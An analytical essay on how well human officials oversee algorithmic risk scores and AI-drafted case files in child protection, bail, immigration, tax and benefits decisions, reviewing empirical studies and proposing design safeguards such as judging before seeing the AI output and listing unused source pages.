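A caseworker with full authority to reject an AI output may still follow it too readily, or reject it for a bad reason. Researchers have found both mistakes, but also a few agencies whose staff used risk scores well. Most of this research studies people who get little special help with the task, and most agencies that use AI also give their staff little special help.

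### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study public administration, ran experiments on automation bias and on *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits what one already believes.

Participants in the first experiment saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some of them that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiment found no evidence of automation bias. A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

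When the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, they did not find selective adherence. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody knows how long such alertness lasts. The teachers were also invented, and the participants had no workload and no real person to worry about.

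Selective adherence is harder to spot than automation bias. Suppose officials receive 100 flags on majority claimants and 100 on minority claimants, and half of each are wrong. If they reject 40 flags on majority claimants but only 10 on minority claimants, their overall override rate is 25%. That looks like healthy scepticism, even though they accepted at least 40 of the 50 wrong flags on minority claimants.

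Ben Green and Yiling Chen found a similar problem in online experiments in 2019, in which people used a risk score to make predictions. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, summarises the results in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but participants were bad at judging when to depart from it and showed racial bias in how they used it. In a 2021 experiment, a risk score led people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without realising it. If officials react to fraud scores in the same way, a score of 87 could make a claimant's hardship count for less, even if the official never consciously decides to trust it. However, most participants were members of the public, and experienced officials may react differently.

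### Hiring and lending with a biased model

In the summer of 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

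To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and then play a game in which each person received money from a lender and chose how much to return. The professionals later chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire for the adding task or to lend to, and earned more if the person they chose performed well.

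About a third of the professionals decided without AI advice. Another third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality among its inputs, and the rest had advice from a "fair" model that did not. The researchers told both advised groups which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals more cautious, since they followed the generic and fair models about equally. When they decided alone, they favoured women and Germans. The generic model strongly favoured men, and professionals who used it discriminated against women. With the fair model, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality gap remained.

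The professionals followed the advice only loosely. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the model every time. Yet this weak influence still reversed the direction of the gender bias. An agency therefore can't assume that a biased model is harmless because its officials often disagree with it.

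Professionals who said they preferred a certain type of applicant also tended to choose that type, and the effect was the same size with either model as with none. As Gaudeul and colleagues conclude, people overrode the fair model partly to suit their discriminatory preferences, but they would have acted on those preferences without any advice.

None of the participants was a public official, and the stakes were a few euros. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An official in an agency with a savings target may well do the same. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary for policymakers, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes and clear guidance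 on overrides.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, led to an accidental test of how child protection staff respond to a risk score. The county's hotline introduced the score in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. It runs from 1 to 20 and reflects how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home or receive another report. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

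For some time, the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and checked how staff had responded to the wrong ones. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, up to the end of 2017.

Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but they chose different ones. Among cases with a correct score high enough to make an investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

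Staff were also good at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have had a higher score, compared with around 30% of the others. These seem to have been good choices, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group they visited, but for only 15% of the rest.

Staff were much less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, and 57% of those that the fault had wrongly marked. What the caller said presumably justified some of these investigations. Below the top scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates.

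This difference matters for benefits and tax, where a false positive is an overestimated risk. The study is the best-known evidence that officials can correct an algorithm, but the officials in it mainly corrected missed dangers. It also does not show that staff could predict harm better than a working model. The "correct" score is only what the model would have calculated from the right inputs, so agreement with it shows only that staff had read the records.

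De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the underlying records, where the information was right, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. New staff who have always had the score may not develop that skill. The tool gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have satisfied staff enough that they stopped opening the records.

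### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar score in one of Colorado's largest counties, this time in a randomised trial. It ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They could see the score for about half of the families, chosen at random. It ranged from 1 to 20 and predicted the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. A family that was reported again stayed in the same group.

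Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score than among those whose teams could not. An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a small difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). Teams that could see the score investigated at the same overall rate, but they investigated more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of those who stayed well.

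The teams did not do this by following the score. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions, but having it did not lead them to investigate more high-scoring children. Most of the model's predictive power came from the family's past contact with child protection, and the model did not use the new allegation. Meeting notes suggest that, with the history already summarised, teams talked more about what had changed. A family with a long record may score 18 even if nothing new has happened, while a family that scores 6 may be worth visiting because of a violent new partner.

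Grimon and Mills explain this by the difference between how high a risk is and how much acting on it would help. The model predicted which children the authorities would remove, but the social workers had to decide which children a visit would help, and these two groups overlap only partly.

Without the score, teams investigated the county's Black children at a high rate, even after the researchers accounted for risk. With it, teams investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, with no clear increase in harm. But Black children made up only about 4% of the sample, so this result is tentative. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the score would have done alone. They could not test this directly because the law barred the county from letting software decide.

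### Judges and bail

The evidence from criminal courts is less encouraging. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided whether a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and nine facts about criminal history. A formula turns the score into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise to return. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyse 1,891 interim cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

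Measuring whether the recommendation improved a judge's decisions is difficult, because nobody can observe how someone on cash bail would have behaved after an unconditional release. Randomly choosing which cases include the recommendation partly solves this problem. In an invented example, a judge decides 100 cases without the recommendation and releases 60 people who then behave well and 15 who do not. In another 100 cases, with the recommendation, the judge releases 63 who behave well and 12 who do not. Nobody knows how many of the 25 people on bail in each group would have behaved well if released. But because the cases were divided at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. With the recommendation, the judge therefore imposed bail on three fewer of these people and released three fewer who misbehaved, making six fewer errors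 in total.

In the actual trial, the recommendation made no significant difference to the number of errors. Nor did it change many decisions:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and recommendation agree | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Recommendation is harsher than the judge | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge is harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The left-hand column shows that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 70% of the time even when the judge had not seen it. Someone who knew only the 75.5% agreement rate would therefore greatly overestimate the recommendation's influence.

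The recommendation alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who would have caused no trouble. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but no substantial effect on racial differences. These findings all come from one county, and Grimon and Mills note that the published trial evaluated a single judge.

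In other courts, however, judges often override recommendations to release people, and so detain more of them, according to evidence Green cites from several American jurisdictions. In Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who discuss that study, add that judges in counties with a larger share of white residents followed the tool more often. Racial disparity can therefore grow even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

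Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also studied bail decisions, comparing judges with the algorithm in cases where the judge had overridden it. Grimon and Mills cite their work as evidence both of questionable overrides and that experts can partly correct an algorithm's bias. Both can be true if judges differ in how well they use what they know. In that case, average results are a poor guide to any particular judge, and a rule that gives every judge discretion will produce bad overrides as well as good ones, depending on the judge.

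*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI tools used in judicial decisions, concludes that they have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. It also finds that researchers still understand little about how judges respond to the tools' advice.

### Why the results differ

Three features of the work explain much of the disagreement between these studies: what information the reviewer has that the model lacks, how easily the reviewer can notice an error, and how much of a burden it is to override the model.

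| Setting | What reviewers knew that the model did not | Could they notice an error? | Cost of an override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | The phone call and the correct records | Often, by opening the records | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Staff corrected many low scores and fewer high ones |
| Colorado county | The new allegation | Partly, by comparing the history with the allegation | None | Fewer injuries |
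| Dane County | Anything beyond age and criminal history | Rarely, because the outcome lay in the future | No formal cost | No fewer errors |
| Joint Research Centre | Nothing, or only gender and nationality | No, because they got no feedback | Lower earnings on average | No better choices, and bias from the generic model |

The Joint Research Centre's experiment put the reviewers at a particular disadvantage because the researchers deliberately gave them no facts about the applicants that the generic model lacked. The fair model lacked only gender and nationality, so anyone who departed from it because of extra information was using what it was designed to ignore. The experiment shows what happens when reviewers have no useful information to add. Their position resembles that of a benefits official who sees a score and the data behind it but never hears from the claimant.

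A wrong input is much easier to notice than a wrong prediction. Allegheny's staff could open a file and see three earlier reports where the model had counted none, but the Dane County judge could not look up whether a defendant would come back to court. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a related distinction between diagnosis, where the answer already exists, and prognosis, where it does not exist yet. Studies have mostly found that people rely on machines too much in cockpits and medical diagnosis, and too little in forecasting.

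Most benefits decisions are closer to diagnosis. Whether a claimant worked in March is a fact, even if a reviewer has to make a phone call to establish it. The bail research may therefore be a poor guide to benefits offices, where excessive trust is probably the greater danger and a reviewer who checks is much more likely to find the answer. But reviewers can still misjudge facts they can observe. Green cites research on live face recognition in London, where police could compare the two faces themselves and still judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

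How hard it is to override a recommendation depends partly on procedure. Allegheny's staff declined to investigate about a third of the cases marked for mandatory investigation, even though they had to ask a supervisor each time, so a moderate obstacle does not stop people who are confident in their reasons. Poland's employment advisers, who feared having to explain themselves to a ministry, changed very few recommendations.

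Reviewers also have to consider who will blame them. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the newspapers may report it, but nobody will ever learn that a person the judge detained would have stayed out of trouble. Similarly, an audit may reveal that an official paid a fraudulent claim, but a wrongful refusal comes to light only if the claimant appeals. These incentives encourage officials to accept flags and override clearances, which is the opposite of what would protect people from false positives. Heavy workloads make this worse, because time pressure and complex tasks tend to increase reliance on the machine.

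The relative skill of the person and the model matters too. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies of people working with AI. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), the review found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses concentrated in decision tasks. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the people, but when it was not, the combination did better than either alone. Presumably, people who are worse than the model cannot tell which of its outputs to reject, so many of their overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one.

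This makes the older field studies less reassuring than they look. The Colorado tool was a fairly simple statistical model that did not read the allegation, so the social workers had plenty to add. A current language model could read the allegation, the case notes and the family's whole history. Ben-Michael and colleagues also had a language model decide the bail cases alone, and in 2024 it did worse than the judge. Models have improved so much since then that this result is mostly of historical interest, and no judge saw the model's advice in that test.

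Researchers know much less about officials who work with language models than about officials who see scores. Allegheny's staff saw only a score, so they still had a reason to open the records. A fluent summary with reasons makes a caseworker feel they have already read the file, and excessive trust therefore seems a greater risk with summaries. This is a guess based on the earlier studies, and researchers should test it in a real benefits office before agencies rely on caseworkers to catch what a summary leaves out.

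### Green's case against oversight rules

Green uses this kind of evidence to criticise human decision requirements themselves. He collected 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches fail.

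The rules on solely automated decisions are the easiest to avoid, because nominal human involvement can satisfy them. Many also let people request a human review afterwards, as Britain's new law does, but Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed.

In his view, discretion does not help, because people are poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong. He points out an irony that automation researchers noticed in the 1980s. An agency buys a model because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Checking is harder than predicting because the reviewer has to evaluate both the case and the model.

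Requiring officials to be meaningfully involved has the same problem. Green argues that most officials in high-stakes settings already have the authority to overrule an algorithm and often use that authority badly. Explanations of how a model works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training.

Green's second objection would apply even if reviewers did their job well. He argues that a promise of human oversight makes a bad tool look acceptable and moves the blame for its mistakes to junior staff. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public objected. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said face recognition had not failed, though he had admitted that the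 system was wrong 96% of the time. His department disciplined the detective, who had not chosen the software.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that never changes a sentence has no use. This criticism is a little unfair, because the court found only that the score had made no difference to Loomis's sentence, and a tool can be useful if it changes only some sentences. But the court considered the scores unreliable enough to need a written warning, and its ruling gives little help to a defendant whose sentence did change because of one.

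Wilson and colleagues call the practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They suggest asking what effect the person in the process has and what evidence there is for it. HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions would have failed that test, because employees decided each one without the payroll check they needed.

### Useful overrides and what would replace the rule

Green's claim that people "cannot reliably perform" the oversight that policies expect is too strong as a general statement. He mentions the Allegheny study only briefly, and he wrote before the Colorado trial had produced results. The results from those two agencies show that officials can add something to a score when they have information the model lacks and time to discuss it. They don't show that the average agency would do as well, and neither case involved benefits or tax. The evidence supports the weaker claim that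 an agency should not assume its reviewers are effective until it has checked.

The irony he describes also depends on the model being better than the staff. In Dane County the model did worse than the judge, so departing from it was not an impossible task. This is only a partial reply, because a recommendation isn't worth showing if it does worse than the judge and doesn't help the judge. Green would agree, since he argues that an agency should improve or stop using a tool that officials must override often, as the EDPS also recommends.

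A stronger reply is that most of his evidence measures how well people predict, whereas human review in a benefits office exists largely to find facts. An official who asks a Robodebt recipient's employer for payslips is collecting evidence that makes the formula's income estimate unnecessary. Experiments in which everyone sees the same facts can't detect this benefit. They do show that it disappears when agencies give reviewers only the model's own data, as many do.

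The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer, because better review can help an agency defend a tool it should never have bought. Even if officials corrected every wrong match, the question of whether police should scan faces at all would remain open. That is a reason to decide the question separately, but not to remove the person who might stop a wrongful arrest in the meantime.

Green also wants to keep that person. He proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, including evidence that people can oversee it as the agency plans. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the justification. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council votes after a public meeting.

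The written justification would depend on how much discretion a decision needs and how far the agency can trust the algorithm. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the work. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. That research would start with laboratory tests on members of the public, move on to tests on the officials who would use the tool, and continue after launch.

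A weakness of the proposal is that if an agency can't show that a tool helps, its staff continue without one, and unaided officials also make mistakes and discriminate. Colorado's social workers investigated Black children at much higher rates before they had a score. A strict burden of proof would have delayed a tool that seems to have prevented injuries, although a trial like Grimon and Mills's is the best way to meet that burden.

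Elected bodies have limits too. A council eager to cut fraud may approve a harsh system, and its members cannot know when they vote that one claimant's flight was cancelled or that another's address is out of date. Through institutional oversight, they can decide whether an agency should use a tool at all, but someone still has to look at individual cases. Oversight and case review work better together than either does alone, and an agency that dropped its human decision requirements before the new oversight procedures existed would leave claimants worse off than they are now.

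Testing before adoption is the part of Green's proposal that agencies could copy most easily. Amsterdam ran a similar test, trying Smart Check on real applications alongside its caseworkers' own choices, and then abandoned the model. The trial compared the model with the caseworkers but did not measure how well caseworkers decide after seeing its flags, which is one of the comparisons Green asks for.

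## Designing the case file and the order of review

An agency controls what its officials see on screen, in what order, and how much work each answer takes, though it can do little about how they think. Researchers have tested several of these design choices, mostly in short online experiments with members of the public. Such experiments are more useful for identifying bad designs than for showing that a design will work in a tax or benefits office.

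### Judging before or after the AI output

In a typical system the official sees the AI's assessment first, then confirms or changes it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the opposite order, using screens modelled on RisCanvi, the software that Catalan prisons use to rate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. About half saw a fictitious AI assessment before giving their own judgment, and the others judged first. In the third case the AI's assessment contradicted the statements.

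| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment was right | 66% | 37% |
| Decision was right with the AI's assessment on screen | 43% | 34% |

People who judged first started out much more accurate, but many abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong assessment. The remaining gap between the groups, 43% against 34%, was not statistically significant. Only 25 of the 150 adopted the AI's answer, while another 67 settled on "medium", which was also wrong. A benefits official who shifted in the same way, from "eligible" to "unsure", might well delay the payment.

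A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and clearer evidence, produced the same pattern. Around 30% of each group decided all three misleading cases correctly. Green and Chen had earlier found that people who judged both before and after seeing a risk score were the most accurate, so the order may matter more in some tasks than others.

Agudo and colleagues conclude that the official should decide first, the AI should serve as a second opinion, and a third person should settle disagreements. Their results suggest that the record of the first judgment is the valuable part of this arrangement. If the software locks that record, a supervisor can see that an official found a claimant eligible at 10:05 and changed the answer at 10:10, after seeing a score but no new evidence. However, the official must read the file before seeing the AI's output, so the agency saves no reading time.

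### Scores, reasons and documents

Showing an official the AI's reasons as well as its score does not always help. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

Given that finding, reasons are useful when the official can easily check them. An official can check "The payslip on page 14 shows £400 more than the claimant declared" in half a minute. "Reported income is low for this occupation" may explain a score accurately, but the official would have to investigate from scratch to test it.

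A Home Office trial suggests that an AI tool can provide references and still save time. The search tool finds and summarises official notes on conditions in other countries for asylum staff, who must still open the full note. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case in a 2024 pilot, and that users said they got sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. The time saving is based on times that staff reported themselves.

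The case file should include the documents that support the flag and any evidence against it, such as the payroll records that HMRC checked only after suspending Child Benefit. Software can search an agency's own databases for such evidence in seconds and show it above the score. There is only indirect evidence that this changes decisions, and an official could wrongly conclude from an empty search result that no evidence in the person's favour exists.

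The screen should also show the error rate. Only about 18% of the prisoners whom RisCanvi rates as high risk go on to reoffend, and the software doesn't show officials this figure. Officials disagree with its ratings 3.2% of the time. They may be right to agree so often, because an 18% risk may be high compared with other prisoners' risk. But a line of text giving this figure could stop them from reading "high risk" as "will probably reoffend".

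### Prompts that make people think

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgments. For example, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. Researchers call these techniques *cognitive forcing functions*.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of withholding an AI's suggestion at first. Online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

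| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI misled them, and nearly half of the answers still followed the AI's mistake. The three did not differ significantly, which makes the quicker ones attractive. A 30-second wait adds half an hour a day for an official who handles 60 flags, whereas deciding before seeing the AI's answer requires the official to examine every file properly.

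People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. An agency that picks the screen design its staff prefer may therefore pick the one with which they catch the fewest errors. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

The results also don't carry over reliably to harder judgments. *AI Watchdog* summarises a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy demanding thought. Simple warnings have a mixed record. They reduced the bias people picked up from an AI in the simulated medical task of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, but had no noticeable effect on the professionals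 in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment. A prompt that sends the official to a particular document is probably a better use of 30 seconds than a general instruction to reflect.

### When rejecting the advice takes more work

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) recommends people for immigration enforcement steps, including preparation for removal from the UK. It applies fixed rules and, according to the department, uses no machine learning. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation.

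The campaign group Privacy International obtained the training manuals after a year of information requests. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* says caseworkers have to write an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. They also have less time to change their decision after accepting a recommendation than after rejecting one. In a complaint to the ICO, Privacy International (2025) says the explanation rule applies to all the tool's uses.

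The Home Office answers that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that accepting one doesn't carry out the action because staff must still enter it in the main casework system. The ICO's 2024 decision on the information request records the department's statement that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. These points are relevant, but rejecting a recommendation still takes more work than accepting one. Privacy International reports that, according to a solicitor whose firm has examined clients' records, officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. It is reasonable to suspect that the extra work leads caseworkers to accept some bad recommendations, but the manuals don't show how often they accept them, so this remains a suspicion.

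Requiring officials to give reasons when they override the tool discourages prejudice and helps developers find faults, but requiring reasons for acceptances too takes much more time. If a caseworker accepts 30 recommendations a day, rejects 10, and spends two minutes on each written reason (invented figures), explaining the rejections takes 20 minutes and explaining every decision takes 80, so a manager will be reluctant to require both. A quicker rule is to have the official select the document that best supports the decision, whether they accept or reject the recommendation. That takes perhaps 20 seconds and is harder to fulfil with a stock phrase.

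Nevada has built a similar imbalance into its unemployment appeals, where AI drafts the ruling. An official who agrees with the draft signs it. If the official disagrees, staff revise the document and the agency investigates what happened, according to TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI*. Investigating errors is good practice, but a busy official may sign a draft they slightly doubt to avoid an investigation. The agency could prevent this by also investigating some of the signed drafts.

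### When a second reviewer helps

Under RisCanvi, when an official changes a rating, a second person must validate the change. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to decline a "mandatory" investigation. Both rules put the extra check on overrides, which guards against missing a dangerous case but does not protect someone the software has wrongly flagged. A benefits agency worried about false positives should put its second reviewer on cases where the first official has confirmed the flag and intends to refuse or stop a payment. It can check a sample of overrides for favouritism.

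Two reviewers are independent only if the second forms a view without seeing the first one's conclusion and their sources of error differ. The second condition is much harder to meet. Suppose that 100 people have been wrongly flagged and that each reviewer would miss 30 of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about nine of the same people.

Now suppose that in 15 of the 100 cases, the document that would clear the person is missing from the file that both reviewers read. Both will miss all 15. If each also misses 15 of the other 85, independently, they will both miss about three of those. Together they now miss about 18 cases instead of nine, although each reviewer still misses 30. Giving the second reviewer another source, such as the original letters or a phone call to the claimant, helps more than adding a third reader of the same file.

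A full second review doubles the time officials spend on a case. If a review takes 20 minutes and 30% of cases lead to a harmful decision, a second review of those cases adds six minutes to the average. Agudo and colleagues propose sending a case to a third person only when the official and the AI disagree, which often takes less time. But then nobody rechecks cases where the official and the AI made the same mistake.

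### When AI writes the file

All of these safeguards depend on the official having an independent file to compare with the AI output. The official doesn't have one if a language model prepares the file.

The IRS is piloting such a system for returns that other models have flagged as possible fraud or identity theft. Bracken (2026) reports in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud* that an AI agent would read what the taxpayer sends back, summarise it, "build a case" and pass it to an employee for a decision. Jim Clifford, the IRS official in charge of this work, called these steps "rote" and said a person would always make the judgments. He gave no date for deployment.

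Organising letters is rote work, but choosing which of a taxpayer's arguments to include in the summary takes judgment. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, points out that the report leaves open whether the employee will receive the original pages and how anyone would detect an omission. If the employee receives only the summary, even judging the case before seeing a recommendation helps little, because the AI has already chosen the evidence.

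The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. In the 2024 pilot, it cut the time caseworkers spent reviewing a transcript by 23 minutes, or 32%. The Home Office reported that technical specialists checked every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers never saw those summaries, so the pilot did not test whether they would have noticed the errors.

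The Home Office found that decisions made with and without the tool passed its quality checks at similar rates. This is reassuring only about summaries that a specialist has already approved. The 23-minute figure also excludes the specialists' time, and comparing a summary with a 50-page transcript is slow. Caseworkers said in interviews that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of such influence.

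The tool's designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. Only 26 people answered the survey, and six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the tool used a GPT-4-based model. That model is now very old, and a current one would probably make fewer errors. Caseworkers who rarely find errors would have less reason to open the transcript, so they might be more likely to miss the errors that remain.

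In April 2026 an MP asked what would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers. The minister's reply, in the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), stressed that staff cannot use the tool to decide a claim. Another Home Office answer that spring, also titled *Asylum*, said the tool was not yet in operation. Outsiders can check little of this. The department refused to disclose its prompts, according to the Open Rights Group, and ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) let it withhold the information a requester had sought about the evaluation. A legal opinion covered by EIN, an immigration law information service, adds that asylum seekers don't see the summaries, although they are the most likely to spot a missing fact.

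Nevada goes further and has AI draft the ruling. A *referee*, the official who decides an unemployment appeal, holds a hearing by video. Google's software then reads the transcript and documents, compares them with the law and drafts a decision for the referee to sign. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the launch was weeks away. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong law and failed to use all the documents. The agency's director said it had fixed both faults.

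The contract requires the software to reach a decision that state workers judge correct in nine cases out of ten. This standard allows 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000, and the final error rate depends on how many of them referees catch. It also covers only the result, so a draft can pass even if it ignores a document that happened not to matter. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award application by Nevada's employment department (DETR), claims that the tool has cut turnaround by up to 75% and "significantly improved" consistency, but it gives no error figures.

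AI appears to save time on rulings. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reports that writing one took an average of three hours without AI. The software takes about five minutes, and the agency expects human review to add 10 to 30 minutes. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) notes that a Nevada court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own, so mistakes made in a hurried review could be hard to correct.

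Nevada has one advantage over the IRS pilot. A referee who held the hearing has listened to the witnesses and can notice if the draft misrepresents them. The agency could build on this advantage by having the referee record the outcome and the main reason right after the hearing, before the software produces anything. That would take a few minutes per appeal. It would not help if the ruling were signed by someone who did not attend the hearing.

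### A summary that leaves out one page

In this hypothetical case, the IRS holds a taxpayer's refund because her return claims $9,000 in tax withheld from her wages, while her employer reported $2,000. She sends 31 pages, including a letter, payslips, bank statements and, on page 27, a corrected wage statement in which the employer admits its mistake and confirms the $9,000.

The AI agent's summary reads: "The taxpayer disputes the discrepancy. She provides payslips for seven months and bank statements. The employer's report shows $2,000." Every sentence is true, but an employee who reads only this would probably refuse the refund and would have no reason to think the file was incomplete.

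The times below are invented, and assume that a page takes half a minute to read.

| Design | Would it reveal page 27? | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| The employee judges from the summary before seeing a recommendation | No | 2 minutes |
| The agent explains its recommendation | No, if it relies on the same summary | 1 minute |
| The screen makes the employee wait | No | 30 seconds |
| A second employee reads the same summary | No | 5 minutes |
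| Each sentence of the summary links to its source page | Not by itself, because nothing links to page 27 | 3 minutes |
| The screen lists every page received and marks those the summary did not use | Yes, if the employee opens the unused pages | 4 minutes |
| Another AI model searches the originals for evidence in the taxpayer's favour | Probably | 2 minutes |
| The employee reads the whole reply before the summary | Yes, barring a lapse of attention | 15 minutes |
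| The taxpayer checks the summary before the decision | Yes, if she replies | Days of waiting, but little staff time |

Links help a reviewer catch false sentences but are nearly useless for finding omissions. The list of unused pages helps with omissions but can miss a false description, since the agent may have "used" page 27 but described it as another payslip. Checking both would take about seven minutes, less than half the time needed to read everything. Ordinary software should compile the list from the scanned pages, so that a page the model overlooked still appears on it.

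Reading the original first is the most dependable choice when a refusal would do serious harm, and for a three-page reply it takes very little time. Some evidence suggests that good reviewers do this unprompted. In an experiment cited by *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 77 people did three tasks, including summarising an article, with a language model that gave them plausible falsehoods. Those who relied too much on the model tended to skip the initial reading and copy whole paragraphs.

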